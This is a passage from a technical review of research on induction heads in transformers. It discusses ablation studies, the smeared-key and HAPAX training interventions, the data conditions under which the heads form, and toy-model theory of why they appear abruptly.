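Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of measure, which Yin and Steinhardt consider the largest factor. They compared two measures on the same models. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads damaged the token-loss difference (the 2022 measure) more than removing function-vector heads did, though the gap narrowed as the models got larger. Removing function-vector heads did more damage to few-shot accuracy. Which heads matter more can therefore depend on the measure.

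The choice of measure doesn't fully explain why the results differ. In models with fewer than 160 million parameters, Yin and Steinhardt found that neither kind of head affected the token-loss difference much more than random heads did. Of the models they tested, these are the closest in size to the small 2022 models with MLP layers, for which Olsson and colleagues rated the evidence that induction heads contribute to in-context learning as strong. Yin and Steinhardt removed groups of heads, protected some heads from removal, and replaced the removed heads' outputs with averages where Olsson and colleagues used zeros. Any of these differences could matter, but the cause is unclear without an experiment that changes one at a time.

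The measure also can't explain why Yin and Steinhardt's results differ from Crosbie and Shutova's, since both used few-shot accuracy. The difference more likely comes from which heads were protected from removal. Crosbie and Shutova protected none, and Yin and Steinhardt agree that removing induction heads hurts more than removing random ones when no heads are protected. Crosbie and Shutova didn't compute function-vector scores, so their results can't show how many of the 31 heads they removed from Llama-3-8B also carry information about the task. Their blocking experiment doesn't settle this either, because it cut off attention to the labels in the examples, which function-vector heads also attend to.

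A head that scores high on both measures may help with few-shot tasks through its induction behaviour, its function vector, or both. Yin and Steinhardt attribute the effect to the function vector, but removing the other induction heads while keeping these only shows that the others are dispensable. The selection also favours function-vector heads. They are chosen for how much they raise the probability of the right answer in few-shot prompts, which is close to what the experiment tests, while induction heads are chosen for their attention to random tokens. Scoring and testing on separate tasks prevents the researchers from picking heads that suit particular tasks, but it doesn't remove this advantage.

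The tasks differ too. Crosbie and Shutova used extractive tasks, in which the right label always appears in the prompt. Many of the tasks that Yin and Steinhardt took from Todd and colleagues are abstractive, such as turning a singular noun into a plural, and for these a summary of the task should help more than copying. This difference would make induction heads look more important in Crosbie and Shutova's results even if both groups had removed the same heads.

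### What an ablation can establish

If removing a head lowers a model's score more than removing comparable random heads does, that is good evidence that the head contributes in that model, on that measure. The evidence is better if the random heads come from the same layers, because removing a random 3% of heads lowers Llama-3-8B's score on the alternating letters by nearly 12 points. Removing a group of heads together reduces the problem of redundancy, though heads just below the cut-off may still do the same job. That could be why Qwen2.5-3B stayed above chance. Saanum and colleagues found heads in these models that attend to the right context without qualifying as induction heads.

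It is harder to establish by ablation whether induction heads account for *most* of in-context learning. In models with MLP layers, the percentages can be misleading. The 113% cut on SST-2 is larger than the whole effect, so removing the heads must also have done another kind of harm. Crosbie and Shutova say that a targeted ablation can't show whether induction heads are the only process involved. The most direct evidence on the 2022 thesis from larger models is Yin and Steinhardt's test on the token-loss difference. It shows that induction heads matter more than function-vector heads on that measure, but not that they produce more than half of it.

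Olsson and colleagues ablated heads at every snapshot, but these ablations don't show whether the formation of induction heads *caused* the ability to appear during training. Removing a head from a snapshot shows only what the head was doing at that point. If the head had never formed, the model might have learned to do the same thing in another way.

Removing heads from a finished model can also miss heads that mattered during training. Yin and Steinhardt conjecture that induction heads are an early stage of function-vector heads. If so, induction heads could be essential for acquiring in-context learning but almost useless by the end of training, when ablating them would show little effect. They think it less likely that function-vector heads combine induction with another mechanism, and that their induction scores fall only because their attention is divided between several functions.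 They suggest removing induction heads during training to see whether function-vector heads still develop.

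## Changing how models are built and trained

Some researchers have changed a model's architecture or training to test whether in-context learning depends on induction heads forming. In 2022, Olsson and colleagues altered the architecture so that induction heads could form more easily. Later researchers stopped rewarding models for copying, or varied the amount of repetition in the training text.

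### Smeared keys

In an ordinary transformer, an earlier head has to supply the keys with information about the preceding token. Olsson and colleagues built it into the architecture instead. In their smeared-key models, each head has one extra trainable number, α, which mixes two keys:

key used at position j = σ(α) × key of token j + (1 − σ(α)) × key of token j−1

The function σ maps α to a value between 0 and 1. At 1 the head is an ordinary head, and at 0 it looks up each token by the token before it.

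In the earlier text "fox ink jug oak fox", with a single layer and σ(α) = 0, the token "ink" carries the key of "fox", so the query from the final "fox" matches it. The attention scores are the same as in the two-layer toy model, and "ink" again gets a weight of 0.916. At σ(α) = 0.5 the head works badly, because "ink" and both copies of "fox" each carry half of the key for "fox". Each of the three gets a weight of about 0.29, and the head promotes "fox" more than "ink". A smeared-key model therefore still has to learn induction, but it doesn't need a second layer to do so.

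Olsson and colleagues reasoned that if induction heads are the primary mechanism of in-context learning, a one-layer smeared-key model should go through the phase change, and deeper models might do so earlier than usual. If induction heads are only one of several major contributors, the researchers expected part of the in-context learning score to improve early and the rest at the usual time.

They trained smeared-key models with one and two layers, each with an ordinary control that had the same training. The one-layer smeared-key model went through the phase change and its control did not. The two-layer smeared-key model went through it earlier than its control. (The paper's main text claims the earlier timing for "two-layer and larger" models, but its technical notes list only one- and two-layer ones.)

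The two-layer smeared-key model was trained on the same text and schedule as its control, but its phase change came at a different point, so the text and schedule alone did not determine the timing.

The shared-cause objection is that induction heads may be only one product of learning to combine layers. The one-layer result bears on this objection because a one-layer model has no layers to combine. Giving its heads access to the previous token is enough to produce a jump without any mechanism that needs two attention layers.

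This doesn't show that ordinary deep models get their jump in the same way, because they can combine layers and may use the other mechanisms too. The two-layer smeared-key model is a partial check. If combining layers made a separate contribution, a second rise should have appeared at the usual time, but Olsson and colleagues describe a single, earlier phase change. However, the experiment covers only small models, which have the least capacity for the other mechanisms.

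The intervention is also less specific than it looks, because a head that has access to preceding tokens can use them for more than exact matching. For example, it could attend to whatever followed a word *related* to the current one, which is closer to the fuzzy rule of the 2022 thesis than to literal copying.

Olsson and colleagues grade the argument "medium" for small models and "weak" for large ones. They take it as evidence that induction heads are the "minimal mechanism" for a large increase in in-context learning. That is a reasonable reading of the score, but other abilities may depend on the same change.

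### Taking away the reward for copying

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, instead discouraged induction during training. Their method, HAPAX, leaves the architecture unchanged but omits the loss on tokens that induction could have predicted correctly. It is named after *hapax legomenon*, a word that occurs only once in a text.

Normal training averages the loss over every position. HAPAX leaves out a position if the token there and the token before it have already occurred as a pair earlier in the same window:

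HAPAX loss = −(1 / number of positions kept) × sum over kept positions of ln(probability of the actual token)

The model still reads the omitted tokens as context. A token that recurs after a new neighbour stays in the loss, because induction could not have predicted it. For the text "fox ink jug fox ink oak":

| Position | Token | Has the pair occurred before? | Counts in the loss? | What induction would predict |
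|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | ink | no | yes | nothing |
| 3 | jug | no | yes | nothing |
| 4 | fox | no | yes | nothing |
| 5 | ink | yes ("fox ink") | no | ink |
| 6 | oak | no | yes | jug |

At position 5 induction predicts the right token, but the loss leaves that position out. At position 6 induction predicts the wrong token, and the loss includes the error. HAPAX therefore removes the reward for copying and also trains against it, because predicting whatever followed the same token before is always an error at the positions included in the loss.

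Şahin and colleagues trained two models with a billion parameters each from scratch, one normally and one with HAPAX. Both used the settings of the public Pythia models and the same 41.7 billion tokens from the Pile, a large mixed collection of text. HAPAX left 31.7% of those tokens out of the loss.

To check that copying had suffered, the researchers showed the models 25 random tokens, repeated the sequence without its last token, and tested whether they predicted the missing token. At the end of training, the HAPAX model's accuracy was 66% below the ordinary model's. The HAPAX model also did worse on nearly all extractive tasks where the two differed significantly. When the task was to pick the first of three words, the ordinary model was right 94.9% of the time and the HAPAX model 19.1%.

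A model that learns from a third fewer tokens might be worse at copying for that reason alone. Şahin and colleagues therefore trained a control that left out the same number of positions in each text, chosen at random. After 5,000 steps, the control repeated random tokens with 93.5% accuracy, against 93.7% for the ordinary model and 13.3% for HAPAX, so it clearly matters which positions are left out. They lacked the computation to train the control further, so it covers the period in which copying appears but not the rest of training. HAPAX's accuracy was 86% below the ordinary model's at 5,000 steps, but 66% below at the end of training.

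### Abstractive tasks without the phase change

The main test used 34 abstractive tasks, such as naming capitals or turning singular nouns into plurals, with five examples in each prompt. Some of these tasks have only a few possible answers, so the right answer often appears in the examples and a model can get it by copying. Şahin and colleagues also ran a version in which no example shares its answer with the question. They repeated the comparison with models of 2.8 billion parameters. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

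| Model size | Test | Ordinary training | HAPAX |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | Standard | 20.6 | 19.5 |
| 1 billion | Answer excluded from examples | 15.1 | 22.1 |
| 2.8 billion | Standard | 23.0 | 25.2 |
| 2.8 billion | Answer excluded from examples | 18.4 | 30.3 |

The standard results are close. When the answer can't appear in the examples, HAPAX does clearly better, and on the smaller models it scores higher on 26 of the 28 tasks with a significant difference.

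That second comparison somewhat favours the HAPAX model, which was trained not to copy. If a task has two possible answers, excluding the right one leaves five examples that all show the wrong one, so a model that copies labels will fail almost every time. On sentiment classification, the ordinary billion-parameter model fell from 64.6% to 2.7% when the right answer was missing from the examples, while the HAPAX model rose from 17.4% to 36.8%.

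Tasks in which nearly every question has its own answer are a fairer comparison, because excluding the answer changes little or nothing. HAPAX did better on most of these too, scoring 42.3% against 29.6% on capitals, 76.6% against 63.9% on plurals, and 78.2% against 55.3% on past tenses. An exception was capitalising a whole word (59.0% against 78.2%), perhaps because the answer is nearly a copy of the word in the question.

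The ordinary model's tendency to copy may have held it back. When Şahin and colleagues had both models continue short passages, the ordinary one soon began repeating itself, and an automated judge rated 84% of its continuations as not fluent.

The abilities also appeared at similar times. In two further pairs of runs, accuracy with the answer excluded stayed below 3% in both models until step 3,000 (about 6.3 billion tokens), then rose in both. The ordinary models' in-context learning score had already peaked at step 1,600 (about 3.4 billion tokens). Abstractive few-shot ability therefore came well after the phase change in the ordinary models, and on the same schedule in the models that had no phase change.

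### What the in-context learning score tracks

In those two extra runs, the ordinary models' score rose to 0.45 nats and settled at 0.42, close to the 2022 value. The HAPAX models' score stayed near zero until step 1,800 and then turned negative, which means they predicted the 500th token worse than the 50th. A token late in a text is more likely to complete a repeated pair, and HAPAX had trained its models to give those tokens low probability.

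In the HAPAX models, the score got worse while few-shot accuracy on abstractive tasks held up or improved. Olsson and colleagues had described overall loss as correlating on average with performance on specific tasks, but the HAPAX models don't follow that pattern.

Şahin and colleagues then recalculated the score using only texts in which exact copying could predict neither the 50th nor the 500th token. The ordinary model's score no longer jumped suddenly and looked much like the HAPAX model's. They conclude that the jump mainly marks when the model learns to copy, and suggest this restricted score for tracking abstractive abilities.

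Making induction easier to learn made the jump in the score happen earlier, and training against induction removed the jump. This is good evidence for one part of the 2022 case, that the formation of induction heads causes the jump. But if most of the jump is exact copying, the result shows little more than that copying heads cause copying, and it is little evidence of how a model learns to name capitals from examples.

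### The induction that remained

HAPAX reduced the number of induction heads but did not eliminate them. In the ordinary billion-parameter model, 12 of 128 heads reached a prefix-matching score above 0.8 at some point. Only one head did so in the HAPAX model, and it developed gradually over 1,800 steps. Of the ten HAPAX heads with the highest scores, six lowered the probability of the token they attended to, compared with two in the ordinary model.

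The experiment shows that a model can acquire abstractive abilities without the abrupt appearance of many strong induction heads. It can't show that these abilities would develop with no induction heads at all, because a few weak ones might be enough to get them started.

Yin and Steinhardt conjectured that induction heads are an early stage of function-vector heads. But function-vector heads still developed under HAPAX, and removing them still damaged abstractive performance. The conjecture can therefore hold only in a weaker form, in which some function-vector heads start out as weak or short-lived induction heads.

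Some prefix matching survives even training that punishes copying. Şahin and colleagues suspect this is because previous-token heads are useful for other jobs, such as piecing together words that the tokenizer has split, and later heads can then pick up the information. To test this, they took the output of a layer containing a previous-token head in a trained model and inserted it into an untrained model with random weights. The highest prefix-matching score among the later heads rose from 0.076 to 0.122. The heads that responded most also ranked among the top five in the fully trained model, so part of the tendency to match prefixes seems to come from the random starting weights.

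The basic rule leaves out only exact repeats, so training still rewards fuzzy copying, in which a model matches tokens that are merely similar, such as "National" with and without a space in front. Şahin and colleagues trained with a stricter rule that also leaves out pairs whose tokens have similar embeddings. This removed more than half of all tokens from the loss and cut random copying by 89%.

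This version comes closest to testing the fuzzy rule in the 2022 thesis, and here abstractive ability did suffer. Average accuracy was 10.9% on the standard test, against 20.6% for the ordinary model, and 12.8% against 15.1% with the answer excluded. Perhaps loose copying matters for these tasks, or perhaps the model had too little left to learn from. A control that dropped the same share of tokens at random would help distinguish these explanations, but the random control matched only the share dropped in the basic version. Accuracy on capitals hardly changed (29.1% against 29.6%), but translation improved.

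The main results come from one random seed, but two extra seeds, run on different hardware and with a different number format, gave the same pattern. Accuracy is low on many tasks (the ordinary billion-parameter model averages 4.3% on translation), so the experiment compares two fairly weak models.

### Interventions that failed

Before settling on HAPAX, Şahin and colleagues tried to suppress induction heads directly by adding a penalty for prefix-matching attention, measured on random sequences. The model learned to avoid this attention pattern on random sequences but kept it on ordinary text. When they measured the penalty on the training text instead, prefix-matching scores fell, but the model could still copy random sequences. It had learned to attend one position away from the penalised one and read the information there.

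They also tried resetting the weights of any head whose score passed 0.3. This left a 160-million-parameter model with about three times as many induction heads as normal. When they also reset the optimizer's record of past updates for those heads, training got stuck.

As long as the text rewarded copying, the models learned some way to copy. A model can copy without the attention pattern that the prefix-matching score measures, so a low score doesn't show that a model can't copy. The result also suggests that the training data have more influence than any single head. In work that Şahin and colleagues describe as concurrent, George Wang and Daniel Murfet (2026) could speed up, delay or prevent the formation of induction in a 3-million-parameter model by giving some tokens more weight than others during training.

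### Predicting when the heads form

Aoyama and colleagues changed neither the architecture nor the loss. They varied the training settings and the data, and their formula for the number of tokens at which induction heads emerge, given earlier, starts from a simpler one for the number of updates:

updates until induction heads emerge = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

B is the batch size and C is the context length. Each update uses B × C tokens, so multiplying both sides of the formula by B × C converts it from updates to tokens. Doubling the batch size cuts the number of updates needed by about 23%, and doubling the context length cuts it by about 35%, though either change doubles the tokens used per update.

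Aoyama and colleagues fitted the formula to 35 models. When they added model size as a third predictor, the estimated exponent for size was −0.003 (p = 0.97).

The correlation of 0.986 between predicted and observed token counts makes the fit look better than it is. Both counts contain the factor B × C, which varies greatly across the models, so they would correlate strongly even if the predictions of the number of updates were mediocre. A stricter test fits the formula to four-fifths of the models and predicts the number of updates for the rest. Over five repetitions, the formula explained between 77% and 93% of the variation, which is still a good result with only three fitted numbers.

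The evidence on size is also limited, because all the models above 350 million parameters are Pythia models, which share one batch size and one context length. For that setting, the formula puts the start of the heads' rise at about 390 updates, or 0.8 billion tokens, whatever the model's size. The ordinary models in the HAPAX study used the same setting, and their in-context learning score peaked at step 1,600. This is compatible with the formula, because the score peaks near the end of the rise.

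The formula may also fail at long context lengths. A longer context gives a head more positions to search, and Aoyama and colleagues suggest that this could eventually make induction heads form later, not earlier. That might help explain why the 2022 models, with contexts of 8,192 tokens, changed later than the formula implies.

Models that formed the heads sooner were not always better. With the total number of tokens fixed, larger batches made the heads form sooner, but the final loss on held-out text improved only up to a batch size of 64 and got worse at larger sizes.

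### Repetition decides whether they form

With contexts of 16 tokens or fewer, no induction heads formed, and the formula doesn't apply to those models. Short stretches of text rarely contain a repeated pair. To find out how much repetition is enough, Aoyama and colleagues defined two quantities:

- frequency: the share of tokens that have already occurred in the sequence;
- reliability: how often such a token is followed by the same token as before.

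In "fox ink jug oak fox ink oak elm", three of the eight tokens are repeats (the second "fox", "ink" and "oak"), so the frequency is 0.375. Of these, only the second "fox" is followed by the same token as its first occurrence, so the reliability is one in three.

They generated artificial text from the pair statistics of real English, imposed a chosen frequency and reliability on the second half of each 64-token sequence, and trained 60 small models on different combinations. The results fall on two sides of a boundary, where the best head's prefix-matching score is about 0.5:

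reliability needed = 0.156 × frequency^−0.378

A reliability of 0.20 is enough if half the tokens are repeats, but it has to be about 0.37 if a tenth are, and about 0.89 if one in a hundred are.

Reliability matters more than frequency for forming induction heads. With a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.9, 9% of tokens complete a repeated pair, and induction heads form. Swapping the two values leaves the percentage the same, but induction heads don't form. With the swapped values, copying the previous continuation would be wrong nine times out of ten.

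HAPAX is the extreme case. Exact pairs have zero reliability at the positions that count in its loss, so the boundary implies that no induction heads should form. One strong head did form, probably partly because of the similar tokens, useful previous-token heads and starting weights already described.

The boundary doesn't carry over unchanged to real text. Aoyama and colleagues trained their natural-language models on the web corpus CC-100, where 64-token sequences have an average frequency of about 0.17 and an average reliability of about 0.07. Induction heads emerged in models trained on such sequences, although the boundary requires a reliability of 0.30 at that frequency. A likely reason is that the artificial text repeats at a uniform rate, while repetition in real text is uneven. A name or phrase may recur reliably in one passage while most words do not, and an average hides this.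 Aoyama and colleagues leave open whether a uniform rate is a sensible model of language.

The last set of experiments used text generated from entirely artificial rules. When each token was independent of the one before, no head reached a high prefix-matching score, even with frequency and reliability both at 0.9. Some of these models did show copying on other measures, and the reason is unclear. Close to the boundary, at a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, induction heads formed only when the text had two features of natural language: a few very common tokens with many rare ones, and tokens that fall into categories.

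Corpora differ greatly in frequency and reliability, which affects how far the HAPAX findings generalise. Multiplying the two gives roughly the share of tokens that HAPAX would leave out. For sequences of 2,048 tokens, the averages that Aoyama and colleagues report imply a share of about 9% for CC-100 and a third or more for the Pile, which Şahin and colleagues used. The Pile contains a lot of code, which is highly repetitive. In models trained and tested on ordinary web pages, copying may well account for less of the in-context learning score.

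## Toy tasks and theory of why induction heads form suddenly

Training settings and the amount of repetition in the text affect when induction heads form, but they don't explain why the heads form so abruptly. One possible explanation is that the model reaches some especially instructive text at that moment. Olsson and colleagues couldn't rule this out completely, because the models they trained on the same dataset read the same tokens in the same order.

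*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) provides evidence that induction heads do not form suddenly because of a burst of influential training samples. The researchers estimated which samples contributed most to an induction head and found them spread evenly over training. When they replaced samples from the window where the head formed (steps 1,400 to 1,500), influential samples from earlier or later in training all worked better than random ones. The head kept developing even when they masked 95% of the samples in the window. They conclude that training tokens accumulate steadily until they reach a threshold. This shifts the question from the data to the learning process, which people have studied in artificial tasks small enough to control completely and sometimes to analyse mathematically.

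### A task that needs induction

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, trained two-layer attention-only transformers with eight heads per layer. Each training sequence contains images of two handwritten characters, each followed by its label, and then a query image of one of the two characters, which the model has to label. The researchers assigned labels at random in every sequence, so memorising which character has which label does not help. With 50 characters and five labels, there are 78,400 training sequences, and a normal run took about seven minutes on a 2018 laptop.

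The loss first plateaus at about 0.69 nats, where the model has learned to limit its predictions to the two labels in the sequence but gives them equal probability. The loss then drops abruptly to almost zero, accuracy rises from 50% to 99.99%, and induction heads form during the drop. The trained model also handles characters and pairs of labels it never saw in training.

The toy experiment reproduces, on a small scale, the sudden change observed in 2022. It is useful because the researchers can intervene in the system at will. But they designed the task so that the model has to use the context, which means the experiment can't show how much of a language model's in-context learning depends on induction heads.

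### Clamping parts of the circuit

Singh and colleagues fixed part of the computation at its ideal value from the start of training and let the rest of the model learn. They call this clamping and compare it to optogenetics, which neuroscientists use to control the activity of chosen neurons. To clamp matching, for example, they forced a second-layer head to put all its attention on the correct label.

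The researchers clamped the model's activations (the values it computes) rather than its weights, because two networks can store the same information in different directions of their vectors. A new model's second layer learned much more slowly when given the finished first layer of a network with different random starting weights than when given one trained from the model's own starting weights.

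For the main experiments they kept only one second-layer head, which is enough to produce the sudden drop:

| Part fixed at its ideal value | Part still to learn | Course of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | Plateau, then a drop over about 200,000 iterations |
| Attention to the previous token | Everything else | Much the same |
| Whole first layer | Matching and copying | Plateau, then a drop over about 75,000 iterations |
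| Copying | First layer and matching | Short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 iterations |
| First layer and copying | Matching | Close to a smooth exponential decline |
| First layer and matching | Copying | Smooth exponential decline |

Singh and colleagues conclude that three sub-circuits interact. The first layer attends to the previous token and passes it on, the induction head matches the query to the right key, and the head copies the label to the output. The model learns each one smoothly if the other two are already in place. Researchers had often suspected the first two but tended to assume that copying was easy.

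A simple model shows why three smooth processes can add up to a sudden one. Singh and colleagues use three vectors, but single numbers are enough. Suppose the output is the product of a, b and c, the right answer is 1, and the loss is ½(1 − abc)². Gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, then changes a at this rate:

rate of change of a = bc × (1 − abc)

Each of a, b and c barely changes while the other two are small, however wrong the output is, and this causes the plateau. If all three start at 0.1, the product abc takes about 8.1 units of time to climb from 0.001 to 0.125, but only another 1.4 to reach 0.73. If b and c are instead fixed at 1 and a starts at 0.1, a changes at the rate 1 − a, which is fastest at the beginning, and the product reaches 0.73 after 1.2 units.

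The smeared-key experiment fits this explanation. The altered architecture does roughly what the first-layer clamp does, so the change should come sooner but still be abrupt, because the model must still learn matching and copying together. Olsson and colleagues saw both effects in models trained on real text.

The decomposition is imperfect. The first-layer clamp keeps information about the previous token separate from the rest of the vector, which makes the remaining task easier than in normal training. The loss for matching alone is only "more exponential", so matching may still consist of smaller interacting parts.

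Clamping also avoids a weakness of studying snapshots. Singh and colleagues took snapshots of a normal run, made the matching step perfect in each, and measured the loss. Copying seemed to form suddenly in this test too, because in a normal run its progress depends on the other parts. Training with matching clamped showed that copying forms smoothly.

The three parts also help explain why induction heads form earlier or later. When the researchers increased the number of characters, induction heads formed later because matching became harder to learn. Adding more labels also delayed them, because it made copying harder. Singh and colleagues suggest that a larger vocabulary might therefore delay induction heads in language models, though they didn't test this.

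### Why several heads form

All eight second-layer heads in the full model showed some induction behaviour. Removing any one of them had almost no effect, except that removing Head 3, the strongest, lowered accuracy by a point or two. Singh and colleagues then switched off every second-layer head but one. Head 3 alone reached about 98% accuracy, roughly the same as the other seven together. Several other heads also did well on their own. Removing heads one at a time would have suggested that seven of the eight hardly mattered. This masking problem also complicates ablations in language models.

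The task doesn't need all these heads, even during training. When the researchers trained the model with only one second-layer head, it learned the task whichever head they kept, but more slowly. Extra heads seem to speed up learning, and nothing removes them afterwards. The first layer is also redundant, with three previous-token heads that can each support at least one of the strongest induction heads.

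Head 3 was also the quickest to learn alone, which suggests that the heads compete and that the outcome depends on their starting weights. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) describes a similar competition in a three-layer model with one head per layer, where any two heads can form an induction circuit. The circuit in layers 2 and 3 tends to win when one of its parameters starts large, but the paper calls the winner "complex to predict". But competition alone doesn't explain Singh and colleagues' results. Head 1 emerged second in the full model but was among the slowest when trained alone, perhaps because Head 3 helped it in the full model.

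### From 28D² weights to three numbers

Singh and colleagues found their three parts by experiment, and Tiberiu Muşat and colleagues at ETH Zürich derived similar ones in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*. In their task, the model sees N item-label pairs, then one of the items again, and must give that item's label. Items and labels are random vectors with D entries. Each item also has a random position vector, and its label has the same position vector with the two halves swapped, so the model can learn which label belongs to which item.

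The transformer has two layers with one head each and a final linear layer. To keep the analysis tractable, Muşat and colleagues left out the value matrices and appended each layer's output to the vector instead of adding it. The model has 28D² weights, or 114,688 if D is 64. Yet they prove that 19 numbers describe the weights throughout training, whatever the values of D and N. The proof makes three assumptions:

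- All weights start at zero.
- Every update uses the average gradient over all possible data, not a batch.
- The data have no preferred direction, so rotating all the items and labels together gives an equally likely dataset.

The argument goes through training one step at a time, assuming that the weights currently have the simple structure. If the same rotation or reflection E is applied to all the items and labels, the transformed data are just as likely as the original, so the average gradient stays the same. But calculating the gradient on the transformed data turns each block G that compares items or labels with one another into EᵀGE, so G must equal EᵀGE for every E.

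Few matrices satisfy this condition. Take a 2 × 2 block with rows (p, q) and (r, s). Flipping the sign of the second coordinate turns the rows into (p, −q) and (−r, s), so q and r must be zero. Exchanging the two coordinates swaps p and s, so they must be equal. The block is therefore a single number times the identity matrix, and the same argument works for any D. Blocks that link content to position must be zero because the two kinds of vector can be rotated independently. Blocks that compare positions keep two numbers each, because the swapped halves allow one more option. Every update therefore preserves this structure, and the all-zero starting point has it too. The structure leaves 3 numbers in the first layer, 12 in the second and 4 in the output layer.

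When Muşat and colleagues trained the model with ordinary stochastic gradient descent, the final weights had the predicted structure. Only three of the 19 numbers became large:

- α makes each label attend to the item before it.
- β makes the query attend to the label that has picked up a matching item.
- γ sends the attended label to the output.

These three parameters correspond to the first layer, matching and copying in Singh and colleagues' work. Gautam Reddy had already described an induction head with three such parameters in 2023, but he assumed them. The new work proves the 19-dimensional limit, while its claim that three dimensions are enough rests on an experiment. When the other 16 parameters were held at zero, the induction head formed in much the same way and slightly sooner.

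Natural language badly violates the third assumption because words differ greatly in frequency and have related meanings, so the 19 dimensions shouldn't carry over to language models. The three jobs are more likely to carry over, because Muşat and colleagues found the same division of labour in the weights of a standard two-layer attention-only transformer trained on a similar task.

### The order of learning and the effect of context length

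To calculate how long formation takes, Muşat and colleagues further assume that only α, β and γ can change, training is continuous, all input vectors are at right angles to one another, and the query always repeats the last item. They count a parameter as emerged when it reaches ½. They prove that γ emerges first, after a time proportional to N for large N, followed by β and then α, both after times proportional to N².

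With all weights at zero, attention is uniform, so the second layer returns an average of everything in the sequence. The correct label makes up roughly 1/(2N) of that average. Passing this average to the output is slightly better than predicting nothing, so the output weight γ gets a gradient proportional to 1/N.

**Matching (β).** The second layer can now benefit from attending to the right place. The untrained first layer gives each label an average of the tokens before it, including its own item. The item's contribution to this average also shrinks as 1/N. The gradient is therefore proportional to 1/N², and this stage takes up most of the training time.

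**Previous-token attention (α).** Once the other two are in place, attending to the preceding item pays off strongly, and α grows quickly.

The three-number model cannot learn if it starts at exactly zero, because every gradient is zero there. The transformer can, because uniform attention already passes on a little of the right information. As before, the final stage is fast because the other parts are ready.

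Doubling the number of pairs should therefore roughly quadruple the time until an induction head forms. At a fixed learning rate, this time corresponds to the number of updates. But according to the formula that Aoyama and colleagues fitted to language models, doubling the context length reduces the number of updates by about 35%.

The theorem and the fitted formula are compatible because N and context length are different quantities. In the toy task, only one pair is relevant and the loss counts only the final prediction, so a longer sequence adds distractors without adding predictions to train on. In a language model, the loss covers every position, so a sequence twice as long contains twice as many predictions, and more of them complete a repeated pair. The theorem also assumes that every update averages over all possible data, so it has no equivalent of batch size, which matters in the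 fitted formula.

Distractors also have a weaker effect in real text. Repetitions of a word tend to cluster, and Muşat and colleagues suggest that this shortens the effective context. The delay that Aoyama and colleagues suspect at very long contexts would be the theorem's effect becoming visible. Researchers could test this by adding distractors to language-model training text while keeping the number of useful repetitions the same. For now the theorem explains one way a longer context can delay induction heads, but not the fitted formula.

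### Simple solutions on the way to induction

Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, used a task with an element of chance. Each sequence comes from its own Markov chain, a random process in which the probability of the next token depends only on the current one. Copying whatever came last time isn't good enough, because the same token can have different successors. The model has to estimate their probabilities:

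probability that j follows i = (times j has followed i + 1) / (times i has had a successor + k)

Here k is the number of different tokens, usually two or three. In the sequence A B A A B A B A, A appears four times before the final A, and B follows it in three of those cases. The estimated probability that B comes next is (3 + 1)/(4 + 2), or about 0.67. A model that only counted tokens would favour A, which makes up five of the eight tokens.

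An attention head can calculate such estimates by spreading its attention over all the tokens that followed earlier copies of the current token. Edelman and colleagues call this a statistical induction head. Their two-layer transformers learned it in stages. The models first gave every token the same probability, then used the token counts of the sequence, and after a long plateau switched abruptly to the statistics of token pairs. One-layer models never made this switch. In a version of the task where the next token depends on the previous two, models with three heads per layer went through four stages.

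The token-counting stage seems to slow learning. When Edelman and colleagues trained models on chains in which token counts carry no information, the models learned much faster, even when tested on the original kind of chain. So the plateau may occur not only because the parts depend on one another, but also because a simple partial solution moves the weights in the wrong direction. They leave open how far this applies to natural language.

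They also analysed a simplified model with one matrix for matching and one list of weights for how far back to look. The first gradient step moves the matching matrix towards the right solution, but the list gives the most weight to the current token, which is useless here. Only after the second step does looking one token back get the most weight. As in Muşat and colleagues' proof, the model learns matching before previous-token attention, though the evidence for this order in full transformers is less clear. The analysis also predicted that the first layer would for a while favour looking back any odd number of tokens, although only one back is useful. They then found this pattern in their transformers. Their proof that the model reaches the right solution is more limited, because it uses two training steps and switches to specially chosen examples for the second.

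*Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning* (2025) objects that Edelman and colleagues assume unlimited training data. Their models constantly see new chains, so they gain nothing by memorising old ones, whereas a language model learns a great deal by memorising.

### Several phases instead of one

In all these tasks, the answer appears somewhere in the sequence. *Beyond Induction Heads* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) uses three tasks whose answers do not. Each task assigns its own labels to the same 64 classes of items. A sequence shows four items with their labels under one task and ends with a different, unlabelled item. The model has to infer the task from the examples and recall the new item's label under that task.

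A two-layer transformer with one head per layer learned this in three phases, with a different circuit in each:

| Phase | Accuracy | First layer | Second layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30–40% | The query attends to itself | The query attends to itself |
| 2 | About 75% | The query attends to the labels | The query attends to itself |
| 3 | 100% | Each label attends to its item | The query attends to the labels |

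In phase 1 the model ignores the examples and guesses one of the labels the item has under the three tasks. In phase 3 it uses the examples fully, and its first layer does the same job as a previous-token head.

Phase 2 is stranger, because the model reads the labels without checking which items they belong to. Minegishi and colleagues explain why this helps with a simpler case of two tasks, K classes and a different label for each class. The query has two possible labels. If one of them appears in the examples, it belongs to another item, so the other must be right. Their formula for the accuracy with four examples reduces to:

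accuracy = ½ + 2/(K − 1)

This gives 79% for 8 classes and 56% for 32, and models restricted to this circuit matched the predictions closely. With 128 classes the gain would be under two points, which explains why models with many classes skipped the phase. The circuit may also help explain an earlier finding that language models still do well on few-shot prompts with shuffled labels.

When the researchers used only one task and always included the query's item among the examples, the usual single jump returned. So training shows a single phase change on tasks that copying can solve, but can show several on a task that requires inference. Similarly, language models' few-shot ability on abstractive tasks appears well after the jump in copying.

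With two heads per layer, accuracy rose mostly smoothly instead of in steps, although attention patterns inside the model still changed abruptly. One head specialised in the phase 1 circuit and the other in something like the phase 3 circuit. If the same happens in language models, many sudden changes could occur while the loss curve stays smooth, and the bump that led to the discovery of the phase change would be an unusually visible sign of such a change.

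Minegishi and colleagues looked for their final circuit in GPT2-XL, a 48-layer language model, using sentiment prompts with two examples. Attention from labels to their texts was strongest in early layers, and attention from the query to the labels was higher in middle and later layers. They expected this order, but an ordinary induction circuit would also produce it. They could only examine the finished model, so the test doesn't show whether the circuit formed in phases.

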